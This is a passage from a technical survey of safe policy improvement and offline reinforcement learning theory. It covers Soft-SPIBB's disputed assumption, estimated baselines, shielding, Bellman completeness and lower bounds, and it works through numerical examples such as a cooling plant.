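With a threshold of 20, SPIBB may change the policy freely for an action with 20 visits, and not at all for an action with 19. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget. Their algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, requires the new policy to satisfy, in every state,

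Σ_a e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ B,

where B is the budget and e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). Shifting probability to or from a well-observed action uses up little of the budget, and the same shift for a rare action uses up much more. SPIBB is the special case in which e is infinite for rare pairs and B/2 for all others.

In the chiller example, with δ = 0.05, e is about 0.30 for two chillers (98 decisions) and 2.09 for one chiller (2 decisions). Moving a probability m from one action to the other uses 2.39m of the error budget, so a budget of 0.05 limits m to 0.021. On the quarter of logs where the single chiller looks perfect, Soft-SPIBB raises its use from 2% to about 4% of steps, which lowers the return by 0.08. Plain batch learning lowers it by 3.92 on the same logs. On the other logs, Soft-SPIBB stops running one chiller, which SPIBB cannot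 do, and raises the return by 0.08.

The algorithm uses the budget by moving probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of budget. It does this in every state, recomputes the Q-values and repeats. Nadjahi and colleagues also describe an exact version that solves a linear programme in each state, but it is much slower and performs about the same.

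### The disputed assumption

Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety bounds. The simpler one covers policies whose actions have a non-negative average advantage over the baseline in every state of the estimated model. Such a policy falls short of the baseline by at most B × V_max / (1 − γ). Soft-SPIBB is guaranteed to meet this condition only if it stops after one round of improvement. In later rounds it values actions assuming that the improved policy will act afterwards, and some of those actions would be poor choices if the baseline acted afterwards instead.

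For the full algorithm, the proof has to bound the error in the new policy's estimated Q-values. The error at a pair is at most its own model error, e(s, a), plus γ times the average error at the pairs that follow, and those errors depend on later pairs in turn. To stop the sum from growing, Nadjahi and colleagues assume that there is a constant κ < 1/γ such that, for every pair (s, a),

E[ e(s′, a′) ] ≤ κ e(s, a),

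where s′ is the next state and the baseline picks a′. The model errors then add up to at most

e(s, a) × (1 + κγ + (κγ)² + …) = e(s, a) / (1 − κγ),

and the budget limits what the new policy's departures from the baseline can add. If κγ is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum and the proof fails at this step.

The assumption means that the next step can't be much more uncertain than the present one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that simple branching violates it. Suppose an action leads to n final states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the action, it contains about N/n visits to each final state, so the error bound there is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption requires the error bound to grow by a factor of less than about 1.05, but with two final states it grows by a factor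 of about 1.41. More data do not help, because all the counts grow in proportion.

Merging paths have the opposite effect, since a state that many others lead to gets more visits. But the assumption must hold for every pair. Scholl and colleagues checked it on the randomly generated environments from Nadjahi and colleagues' trials and found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied it for discount factors above 0.6.

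The counterexample means that Soft-SPIBB is no longer proven safe in general, but it does not show that the algorithm returns bad policies. The bound is still valid where the assumption holds, though the assumption seems to fail in almost all cases of interest.

Scholl and colleagues also question a step in the proof of the simpler bound, where Nadjahi and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the baseline's Q-values in the estimated model. The inequality applies to averages of independent observations, and these Q-values are not such averages because each one depends on the estimated transitions of many other state-action pairs. Scholl and colleagues say only that they know of no way to justify the step, which leaves a gap in the proof but does not show that the bound is false.

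### The repaired algorithm and its cost

The repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, estimates the baseline's Q-function a second time by averaging the returns logged after each visit to a state-action pair. It keeps the budget and also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions be worth at least as much as the baseline's according to these averages.

By the performance difference lemma, the new policy's gain is the discounted sum of its advantages over the baseline. The added condition ensures that the estimated part of each advantage is never negative, and the budget limits the loss from estimation errors to B × G_max per step, where G_max is the largest absolute return possible in a single run. The new policy therefore falls short of the baseline by at most B × G_max / (1 − γ), with probability at least 1 − δ. The error bound no longer contains the factor 2^|S|, because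 the algorithm estimates one number per state-action pair instead of a distribution over next states.

In exchange, the theorem requires the recorded returns for each state-action pair to be independent. Returns from two visits to a pair in the same run are not, because they share most of their later rewards. With many separate episodes, one could keep a single return per pair from each episode, but a cooling plant that never restarts has no separate episodes.

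Scholl and colleagues tested the guarantee on Wet Chicken, in which a boat on a river of 25 squares receives more reward the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it falls over. Returns lie between 0 and 80, so G_max is 40 once they are centred on zero. With γ = 0.95 and a budget of 0.01, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 8 from the baseline's return of 29.5. The table gives the average return over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, for Hoeffding's inequality and for a bound that also uses the observed variance, as high-confidence policy improvement does.

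| Transitions in the log | Hoeffding | Variance-based |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The return was at least the guaranteed 21.5 in every run. The best possible return is about 43, so even a million transitions (an average of 8,000 per state-action pair) yield only part of the available improvement when the guarantee is this tight.

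SPIBB would do worse under the same requirement. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.07 million visits per pair. Scholl and colleagues calculate 1,832,114, but that number corresponds to δ = 0.95. With either threshold, SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged on all the logs in the table.

### Estimating the baseline from the log

To run SPIBB or Soft-SPIBB when the baseline's action probabilities are unknown, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, use the observed proportions N(s, a) / N(s), and equal probabilities in states that the log never visits. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a shortfall of at most ζ with probability 1 − δ when it knows the baseline. According to their theorem, the estimate raises the probability of failure to δ + 2δ′ and the allowed shortfall to

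ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) ),

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and N is the number of trajectories, not the number of transitions. Steps within one trajectory depend on each other, so a long log from a few trajectories can still give a poor picture of the baseline.

With 25 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, returns can be at most 20 and the added term is about 5 for 10,000 trajectories. Reducing the term to 1 takes about 252,000 trajectories, which would be 690 years of operation if each day at the cooling plant counted as a trajectory.

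No setting of the algorithm can reduce this term. If the baseline is known, a user can avoid all risk by raising SPIBB's threshold until it returns the baseline itself, but an estimated baseline may already be worse than the real one. Simão and colleagues point out that some such term is unavoidable, because otherwise one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee relative to that policy. At practical thresholds, SPIBB's own term is a bigger obstacle than the added one. In the same environment, it is about 2,560 at a threshold of 20.

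The proof compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, then the estimated baseline with the true one. The first comparison applies the original guarantee as if the estimated baseline had produced the log. Simão and colleagues justify this by noting that the estimate is the policy most likely to have produced the recorded actions. However, the original guarantee is for a baseline fixed before anyone sees the data, and the estimate is computed from the data. The second comparison treats the estimate and the log as independent, on the grounds that their dependence can only bring them closer together. Both steps are plausible, but neither is fully derived, so I would give this theorem less weight than the original.

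### Two outcomes at a time

Wienhöft and colleagues remove the factor 2^|S| from SPIBB's theorem by rewriting each transition as a series of transitions with at most two outcomes. Suppose an action leads to states A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the rewritten environment, it leads to A with probability 0.4 and otherwise to an auxiliary state. That state leads to B with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a second auxiliary state, which leads to C with probability 2/3 and to D with probability 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original ones. The auxiliary states have a single action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy has the same return as before.

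The logged data are converted in the same way, so a recorded move to C becomes "not A", then "not B", then "C". This conversion happens only in the proof, and the user runs SPIBB exactly as before. Each state-action pair now has at most two successors, but the number of states rises to at most |S|²|A|. The logarithm in the theorem therefore changes from ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) to ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), and the required number of visits grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of linearly.

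A choice between two outcomes is like a coin toss, for which the error can be bounded more tightly. Wienhöft and colleagues place a uniform prior on the coin's bias, so the posterior is a beta distribution, and they read the error from its quantiles. This lowers the requirement further. It also makes δ a Bayesian probability over environments, under a prior that the user may not share.

The next table applies the formulas to an environment with 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring any predicted improvement. The entries are in millions of visits per state-action pair.

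| States | Original SPIBB | Two-way choices | With beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 101 | 21.8 | 16.7 |
| 250 | 235 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 27.7 | 22.5 |

Wienhöft and colleagues say that two-way choices reduce the data requirement by a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5 at that size and about 10 at 250 states. They acknowledge that the requirement is still far too large to meet in practice. At one decision every fifteen minutes, collecting even the smallest number of samples in the table would take nearly 400 years for a single state-action pair.

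Their experiments therefore use the bounds indirectly. They picked a practical threshold for SPIBB, calculated the ζ that the original theorem gives for it, and found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under the new bounds. They ran SPIBB 1,000 times for each threshold and log size on a 25-state grid, Wet Chicken and the 376-state Resource Gathering task. On the grid, the version with the beta distribution needed about half as much data as the original to start improving on the baseline. However, any lower threshold lets the policy change sooner, and all these thresholds were far too low for a useful guarantee. The trials show that SPIBB works with a lower threshold on these tasks, but they don't test the new bounds.

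### Known relations between transition probabilities

Knowing more about the environment can also reduce the amount of data needed. Engelen and colleagues assume that the user knows which transition probabilities are equal, but not their values. On a slippery grid, for instance, the unknown probability of slipping may be the same in every square. In the cooling plant, a fan might be equally likely to fail at any outdoor temperature.

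This version of SPIBB pools the counts of all state-action pairs that are assumed to share the same transition probabilities. Forty pairs with five visits each count as one pair with 200 visits, both for estimating the transitions and for passing the threshold. The pooled estimate is reliable only if the assumption holds. If the fan fails more often in hot weather, for example, the estimate is wrong for hot days, and a longer log will not correct it.

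They also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the best return a policy could guarantee if an opponent chose among the possible outcomes. For each action, they calculate the return if a helper chose instead. An action whose best case is below the state's guaranteed return cannot be optimal, so they delete it. A more thorough method applies an automatic solver to the unknown probabilities themselves, but it proved impractical. On the grid, one solver took six hours to establish that it could not remove a single state-action pair, and another had not finished after twelve.

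Engelen and colleagues ran 1,024 trials per setting on the grid, Resource Gathering, Pac-Man, Taxi and a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. With a threshold of 200, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in rock-paper-scissors. Deleting actions reduced the data needed only in Taxi and Pac-Man, by a factor of up to about 100.

In Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some policies fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than without it because one unlucky estimate then affects many states. Raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed this in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses stayed within the allowed ζ, which was about 2,895 in Taxi and 41 in rock-paper-scissors. This is weak reassurance, because with a threshold of 200 and a discount factor of 0.9 or more, ζ is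 larger than any possible loss.

### Blocking risky actions

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues blocks dangerous actions before SPIBB chooses among the rest. It requires the user to know which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each transition probability. For each action, it then calculates the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst transition probabilities in the intervals and the safest choices afterwards. The shield allows the action only if this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the user accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action can be followed by choices that keep the risk at or below θ.

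The new policy may not proceed that way. Suppose one action causes an accident with probability 0.15 and otherwise changes nothing, and another action in the same state leads safely to the target. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows both. A policy that always takes the risky action has an 80% chance of an accident within ten steps and is certain to have one eventually. Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk, which keeps the calculation manageable.

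The shield also changes the baseline against which improvement is measured. Galesloot and colleagues remove the blocked actions from the original baseline, spread their probability evenly over the allowed ones, and apply SPIBB to the result. If the shield blocks a useful action, this shielded baseline may be worse than the original, and a policy that improves on it may still fall below the original. SPIBB's proof also requires that the baseline produced the log, which the shielded baseline did not.

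The experiments ran each method 1,000 times per log size on random environments with 50 states and five traps, Wet Chicken, an 8 × 8 frozen lake with holes, and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. Shielding generally raised both the average return and the average over the worst ten runs, most clearly when the log was small. In the maze, the average return over the worst ten shielded runs was higher than the average over all unshielded runs at every log size. On the frozen lake, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

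The shielded methods were given extra information, namely the unsafe states and the possible transitions, which probably accounts for much of their gain on small logs. In an environment with 1,000 possible transitions and δ = 0.1, the margin around an estimated probability is about 0.22 after 100 visits and 0.84 after 7. If an accident is among the possible transitions, an action can therefore fail a test with θ = 0.2 even after 100 visits without an accident. When every action in a state fails, the implementation allows the one closest to the threshold and any others nearly as good, but the safety theorem does not cover that choice.

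## What Bellman completeness requires and why proofs assume it

Most of the proofs so far rely on counts of state-action pairs. When the critic comes from a function class F instead, any guarantee depends on which functions F contains, and proofs usually assume Bellman completeness. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, describes this assumption as much stronger than realizability and unlikely to hold in practice. Proofs still use it because, without it, an algorithm can fail even when F contains the true Q-function and the log covers every policy well.

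### Two conditions on a function class

In symbols, the two conditions for a policy π are:

- Realizability: Q^π is in F.
- Completeness: T^π f is in F for every f in F.

Completeness is a condition on every function in the class, including badly wrong ones, whereas realizability concerns only the true value function. Completeness also depends on the environment, because the backup T^π averages over the true transition probabilities.

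If F is finite or linear, completeness implies realizability. Applying the backup repeatedly to any function in F gives a sequence that stays in F and converges to Q^π, so Q^π is also in F. The converse fails, as the example below shows.

Enlarging F is the usual remedy in statistics when a class lacks the true function. It preserves realizability but can destroy completeness, because the backup of every added function must also be in F. The class of all functions is always complete, which is why the counting methods of the previous sections did not need to assume completeness. But that class doesn't generalise from one state to another. Error bounds for a finite class grow with ln|F|, which is proportional to the number of state-action pairs for the class of all functions.

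An algorithm that searches for a good policy evaluates many policies, so its proof may need completeness for each policy's backup. Other proofs use the greedy backup, which assumes the best next action according to f instead of the actions of a fixed policy. Golowich and Moitra (2024) compare the two versions of completeness for linear classes, where every function is a weighted sum of given features, in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Completeness for all policies is the stronger version, and it forces the rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in the features if every state has actions with at least two different feature vectors.

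### A fitted backup that diverges

The simplest way to use a critic is to start with any function in F, compute its backup from the log, fit a function in F to the result by least squares, and repeat. If F is complete, each fit has a target in F, so the only error comes from the limited data. Otherwise, the fitting step can make the estimate worse in every round. Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, credit this observation to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996). A two-state example is enough to show it.

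State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there is only one action. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The critic has one feature with weight θ. The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the critic gives the states the values θ and 2θ. The critic's function class contains the true value function, at θ = 0.

Both states lead to state 2, so the backup is 2γθ in both. No multiple of the feature has the same non-zero value in both states, which means that the backup is outside the class unless θ = 0. If the log contains both states equally often, least squares picks the new parameter θ′ that minimises

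(θ′ − 2γθ)² + (2θ′ − 2γθ)².

The solution is θ′ = 6γθ/5, so each round multiplies θ by 1.14 when γ = 0.95. If θ starts at 1, it reaches about 700 after 50 rounds, and the critic's value for state 2 is about 1,400.

The backup reduces the error. In the first round, it lowers the value of state 2 from 2 to 1.9 and gives state 1 the same value. The closest function in the class has values of 1.14 for state 1 and 2.28 for state 2, so the fit raises the value of state 2 above its initial 2. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect log. Coverage is also good. A policy that starts in state 1 spends 5% of its discounted time there and 95% in state 2, so the coverage ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

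Changing the class while keeping the environment shows how completeness can come and go:

| Function class | Contains the truth? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| The zero function only | yes | yes |
| The zero function and the function with values 1 and 2 | yes | no |
| All multiples of the feature | yes | no |
| All functions of the two states | yes | yes |

Whether the estimate diverges also depends on how often each state appears in the log. If 5% of the recorded steps are in state 1 and 95% in state 2, the proportions the policy itself produces, each round multiplies θ by 0.96 and the estimate converges to zero. At γ = 0.95, it diverges only when state 1 makes up more than about 18% of the log. In this example, evaluating the policy that produced the log is therefore safe even though completeness fails.

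### Separating Bellman error from noise

An algorithm could avoid repeated fitting by scoring each candidate critic directly. A natural score is the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on the log, where the squared error of one transition is

( f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π) )².

The average of this quantity has two parts. One is the Bellman error ‖f − T^π f‖², the mean squared distance between f and its backup, which is zero everywhere only when f is the true Q-function. The other is the variance of r + γ f(s′, π), which comes from random rewards and transitions. This variance depends on f, so minimising the sum favours critics that give similar values to all possible next states.

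Suppose that restarting a stalled chiller works half the time. The next step gives a reward of 1 if the chiller is working and 0 if it has failed, and then the episode ends. With γ = 0.95, the true values are 1 after a success, 0 after a failure and 0.475 before the restart. If the log contains all three situations equally often, the true values have an average squared temporal-difference error of 0.075. The values 0.84, 0.16 and 0.475 have an error of only 0.052, so minimizing this error selects the wrong critic even with unlimited data and a function class that contains every function.

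The usual remedy, which Zanette traces to work by Antos and colleagues in 2008, subtracts the error of the best fit to the same targets. Let L(g, f) be the average of (g(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))². The corrected score is

L(f, f) − min over g in F of L(g, f).

Both terms contain the same variance, which cancels and leaves

‖f − T^π f‖² − min over g in F of ‖g − T^π f‖².

If F contains the backup of f, the second term is zero and the score equals the Bellman error. In the chiller example, the true critic now scores 0.075 − 0.075 = 0, and the wrong one scores 0.052 − 0.035 = 0.017.

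If F does not contain the backup, the subtraction removes too much. This happens in the two-state example when the class contains only the zero function and the function with values 1 and 2. The backup of the second function is 1.9 in both states, and its mean squared distance from that function is 0.41. Its distance from the zero function is 3.61, so the best fit in the class is the second function itself. That function therefore scores 0.41 − 0.41 = 0, the same as the true function, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart.

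Two independent next states for each recorded state and action would remove the noise without requiring completeness, but a log from a real plant almost never contains them. The problem also disappears if transitions are deterministic, because only the reward then adds variance. That variance is the same for every candidate, so the uncorrected score ranks the candidates correctly.

Once the Bellman error on the log is small, coverage extends the result to the policy being evaluated. The difference between the critic's predicted return and the true one is at most

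√C_π / (1 − γ) × ‖f − T^π f‖.

At γ = 0.95, with a coverage ratio of 4 and a root-mean-square Bellman error of 0.1, the formula gives 20 × 2 × 0.1 = 4. The proof uses completeness to show that a low score implies a small Bellman error in this formula.

### Errors that grow at every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that no algorithm can be sample-efficient with realizability and good coverage alone if coverage refers only to features. In their environment, the Q-function of every policy is linear in d given features, and the logged data cover all d feature directions equally. Estimating a policy's return over H steps still requires on the order of (d/2)^H observations.

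Each step of the environment has d/2 ordinary states and one special state. The first action leads to the next step's special state, and the second action leads from an ordinary state to the corresponding ordinary state at the next step. The log contains only ordinary states, and both actions appear equally often. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' feature vectors for the first action, divided by √(d/2). Because the Q-function is linear, the special state's value is √(d/2) times the value of an ordinary state where the policy takes the first action.

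With d = 8, that factor is 2. Ordinary states give no reward before the last step, so the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state equals the value of the next special state. That special state has twice the value of an ordinary state at the same step, and this pattern repeats until the last step. An estimation error at the last step therefore doubles at each earlier step, and over 20 steps it grows by a factor of about a million.

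The log's only useful information is the reward in the ordinary states at the last step, which is always +1 or −1. This reward averages 0 in one version of the environment and 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, in the other. The return from the first special state is 0 in one version and 1 in the other. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 4²⁰ observations, or about a trillion.

Completeness fails at the special states. Suppose a candidate critic gives the next special state the value v. The backup for an ordinary state with the first action is v, and the backup for the special state is v plus a reward R. With d = 8, a linear function must make the second backup twice the first, which requires v = R. Only the true value of v equals R, so the backup of nearly every wrong critic is outside the class.

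The same construction rules out finding a near-optimal policy. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard environment, so choosing well requires knowing the return there.

They also give a condition under which realizability is enough. At each step h, a factor C_h measures how far the features the evaluated policy would encounter next extend beyond those in the log. The bound on the squared error grows with the product of these factors. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 at each step multiplies the bound by 6.7, and a factor of 2 multiplies it by about a million. If the evaluated policy produced the log, every factor can be 1.

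### Why good coverage of states is not enough

In Wang and colleagues' example, the log never contains the special states, so the coverage ratio C_π is infinite for a policy that visits them. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would be insufficient even if the coverage ratio were bounded for every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021).

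Their environment has one real decision, at the start. The first action leads to a state W with a known reward. The second leads to a random intermediate state and then to a final state that repeats forever. Only some of the intermediate states are reachable, and these lead to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or to Y, which gives none. The unreachable ones lead to Y or Z.

The log contains reachable and unreachable intermediate states in proportion to their numbers, but no rewards from Z. The environment belongs to one of two families, with the following values at γ = 0.95.

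| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable one leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable one leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded moves to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Return of the first action | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Return of the second action | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The overall proportions of moves to X, Y and Z are the same in both families. To tell the families apart, an algorithm would have to work out which intermediate states are reachable, and one visit to a state doesn't provide enough information for that. Repeated visits would help, but they are rare in a large state space.

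The function class contains two functions, one for each family, and one of them is the exact Q-function of every policy. The coverage ratio is at most 16 for every policy. Still, the number of transitions any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. Nine sensor readings with 100 levels each give 10¹⁸ states. With that many states and up to 50,000 transitions, any algorithm falls short of the optimal return by at least 0.56 on average in some environment of this kind.

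The rewards in Z make all intermediate states equally valuable under the true Q-function, so two functions are enough for realizability. But applying the backup of a Family 2 environment to the Family 1 function gives reachable states three times the value of unreachable ones. A class that is complete for every environment in the two families must therefore contain a separate function for every possible set of reachable states. The number of these sets grows exponentially with the number of states, so ln|F| would be roughly as large as the state space.

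No real policy could record visits to unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem in which the data come from a mixture of distributions that real policies produce. They replace Z with further layers of intermediate states, so that policies reach the informative rewards only with exponentially small probability. The amount of data required is then either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in the coverage ratio or the horizon.

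### Whole trajectories

These theorems concern logs of separate transitions. Real logs usually contain whole trajectories, which also show what happened several steps later. Foster and colleagues left open whether this information would help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) showed that it does not in the worst case. With trajectories from a single behaviour policy, evaluating a different policy can take exponentially many trajectories in the horizon H, even with realizability and a coverage ratio of order H³.

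The difficulty comes from states to which every function in F assigns the same values. If the log rarely contains the same state twice, an algorithm cannot tell these states apart and has to merge them. The merged group's transitions are then an average of its members' transitions, weighted by how often each member occurs in the log.

Jia and colleagues' basic example has three states at each step and merges the first two. Under the evaluated policy, state 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to state 3, where the process stays. The policy therefore leaves the merged group within two steps. But the log contains state 1 far more often than state 2, so in the averaged model the policy usually stays in the group. Over 50 steps, the policy's chance of still being in the group under that model is at least 2.5%, while the group's share of the logged data falls by about half at each step. Coverage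 of the averaged model is thus exponentially worse than coverage of the real environment, and Jia and colleagues proved that the averaged model determines how much data an algorithm needs in the worst case.

Three consecutive steps from a trajectory would be enough to identify which version of this environment produced the log. The final construction hides this information by copying each step many times. At each copy, the behaviour policy is equally likely to stay in the same state or jump to a state drawn from the log's distribution. After ten such choices, the chance that no jump has occurred is below 0.1%. The steps before a jump give no information about the steps after it, so the trajectories are hardly more informative than separate transitions. The evaluated policy never jumps, and its return is the same as before.

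A real plant's log may well be more informative than this one, because the behaviour policy here is designed to erase its own history. The theorem means only that trajectory data cannot replace completeness in a general proof.

### When completeness fails only partly

Older error bounds allow for incomplete classes by adding a term for the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest distance between the backup of any function in F and the closest function in F. This error is zero for a complete class. Otherwise, the term does not shrink with more data, because the proof has to cover the function in F whose backup is farthest from F.

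Zanette improved on this by observing that the critic an algorithm returns is not usually the worst one. With realizability, the violation of completeness vanishes at the true Q-function, and it is small for critics whose Bellman error is small. Zanette defines β as the largest value, over all f in F other than the true function, of

(distance from T^π f to the closest function in F) / (distance from T^π f to f).

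The closest function in F is at least as close as f itself, so β lies between 0 and 1. The corrected score of any critic is then at least (1 − β²) times its Bellman error. As long as β is below 1, a critic with a score near zero must have a small Bellman error. For a finite class, Zanette's bound on the error in the estimated return is

1/(1 − γ) × 1/(1 − β) × √( C ln(|F|/δ) / n ),

where C measures coverage and n is the number of transitions. At β = 0.7, the bound is about three times as large as under completeness, so reaching the same accuracy takes about eleven times as much data.

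In the two-state example, if the class contains all multiples of the feature, β is 0.94 and the factor 1/(1 − β) is about 16, so the bound requires roughly 260 times as much data. Repeated fitting still diverges, which is consistent with the bound because the bound applies to the critic with the best corrected score and covers repeated fitting only if it converges. If the class contains only the zero function and the function with values 1 and 2, β is 1 and the bound is infinite.

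This explains how the impossibility results and the positive results can both be true, but it doesn't give a practical test, because computing β requires the true backup of every function in F, which the user doesn't know. Zanette also notes that finding the critic with the best score may be computationally hard.

Golowich and Moitra study small violations in linear classes, using the greedy backup. Their algorithm returns a policy that competes with any policy that the log covers well. If ε is the inherent Bellman error, the shortfall is at most a constant times (√ε + 1/√n), up to logarithmic factors. The constant depends on coverage, the number of features and the horizon. Halving the √ε term requires a violation at least four times smaller. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general, even with two features and two steps. Earlier work obtained a shortfall proportional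 to ε, but only when the log covers the whole state space or the algorithm can collect new data.

The square root arises because a tiny error in the features can change which action looks best. Suppose there are two actions, and each one's reward is the sum of a known part and an unknown part. The known parts are 1 + ε/2 and 1 − ε/2. The unknown part is +1 for one action and −1 for the other, and the log does not show which. A greedy policy takes the action with the larger known part. Compared with choosing at random, this gains only ε/2 on the known part and may lose 1 on the unknown part.

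In other states, however, the known parts differ by more, and choosing randomly would lose a significant amount of reward. Golowich and Moitra link the two kinds of state through a chain of about 1/√ε intermediate states, each so similar to the next that the policy cannot change much between them, so it must lose about √ε in reward somewhere along the chain. Their algorithm therefore adds random noise of about this size to its critic before choosing an action.

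The constants in the positive result are large. With 10 features, 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the part of the bound due to ε below 1 requires ε to be about 10⁻¹¹ or less, even if the remaining constants are as favourable as possible. The theorem is better evidence of how the loss scales than of how much an operator would lose.

### Deterministic transitions

Even when completeness holds exactly, it can be difficult to use. Mhammedi and colleagues consider linear classes that are complete under the greedy backup, in environments that the algorithm can explore. Earlier methods needed a reasonable amount of data, but they were computationally intractable or relied on strong additional assumptions. Their new algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with polynomial amounts of data and computation, provided that transitions are deterministic, though initial states and rewards may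 be random.

With deterministic transitions, the algorithm can remove the noise from its regression targets by first estimating the expected rewards and then planning as if these estimates were exact. Each target is then a fixed number, and completeness guarantees that some linear function fits all of them. Least squares therefore recovers the backup exactly in every feature direction the data cover, and no error passes to the previous step.

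With random transitions, each target depends on which next state occurred, so the fit is only approximate. The algorithm must also find policies that together reach all relevant feature directions. If it misses part of a direction at one step, the gap can widen at later steps. In simpler models, an algorithm can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, but Mhammedi and colleagues explain that linear completeness alone does not justify this.

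### What the results mean for a baseline

Most of these theorems are about finding a near-optimal policy or evaluating a given one, which is not the same as doing no worse than a known baseline.

| Result | Task | Bearing on a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evaluating a policy, extended to finding a near-optimal one | Evaluating the behaviour policy remains possible |
| Foster and colleagues | Finding a near-optimal policy, extended to evaluation | Limits the gains an algorithm can safely make |
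| Jia and colleagues | Evaluating a policy other than the behaviour policy | Limits comparisons of a new policy with the baseline |
| Zanette | Evaluating a policy, extended to optimisation | Can help evaluate either policy |
| Golowich and Moitra, upper bound | Competing with any well-covered policy | Applies to a baseline that the log covers well |
| Golowich and Moitra, lower bound | Competing with a policy unknown to the algorithm | Does not apply if the algorithm knows the baseline |
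| Mhammedi and colleagues | Finding a near-optimal policy by exploration | No direct bearing, since the data are not a fixed log |

An algorithm that knows the baseline can always return it, so no impossibility theorem can rule out safe policy improvement itself. The theorems limit how often the algorithm can safely return anything else. Suppose the baseline in Foster and colleagues' environment takes the first action, for a return of 6.8. Switching to the second action would raise the return by 2.2 in Family 2 and lower it by 2.3 in Family 1. If the log is too small to distinguish the families, an algorithm that switches on at most 5% of logs in Family 1 will switch barely more often in Family 2, so it meets the criterion but rarely improves on the baseline.

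If the baseline produced the log, averaging the recorded returns gives an easy estimate of its return, without any function class. With returns between 0 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 1,000 independent trajectories within 0.86 of the true value with 95% confidence. The new policy's return is harder to estimate. Other assumptions can replace completeness for that estimate, and some algorithms that score a policy by its advantage over the behaviour policy still guarantee improvement without completeness.

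## Pessimistic value estimates and when they yield a degenerate policy

Avoiding a bad policy takes less information than finding the best one. An algorithm can score each policy by the lowest value consistent with the logged data, so that when data is lacking, it misses an improvement instead of performing worse. Petrik and colleagues computed this lowest value over a set of transition models. In large state spaces, most methods compute it over a set of critics. These methods minimise either the policy's return or its gain over the baseline, and how they behave with poor critics depends on which one they minimise.

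In this section, the baseline π_b is also the behaviour policy unless stated otherwise, and E_μ is an average over the logged states and actions.

### Absolute pessimism

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out absolute pessimism for general function classes. For each policy π in a class Π, their algorithm calculates the corrected score from the previous section for every critic in F, and keeps the critics that score at most ε. It rates π by the lowest return that any remaining critic predicts from the starting state s₀, then returns the policy with the highest rating:

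π̂ = argmax over π in Π of min over f in F(π, ε) of f(s₀, π),

where F(π, ε) is the set of remaining critics.

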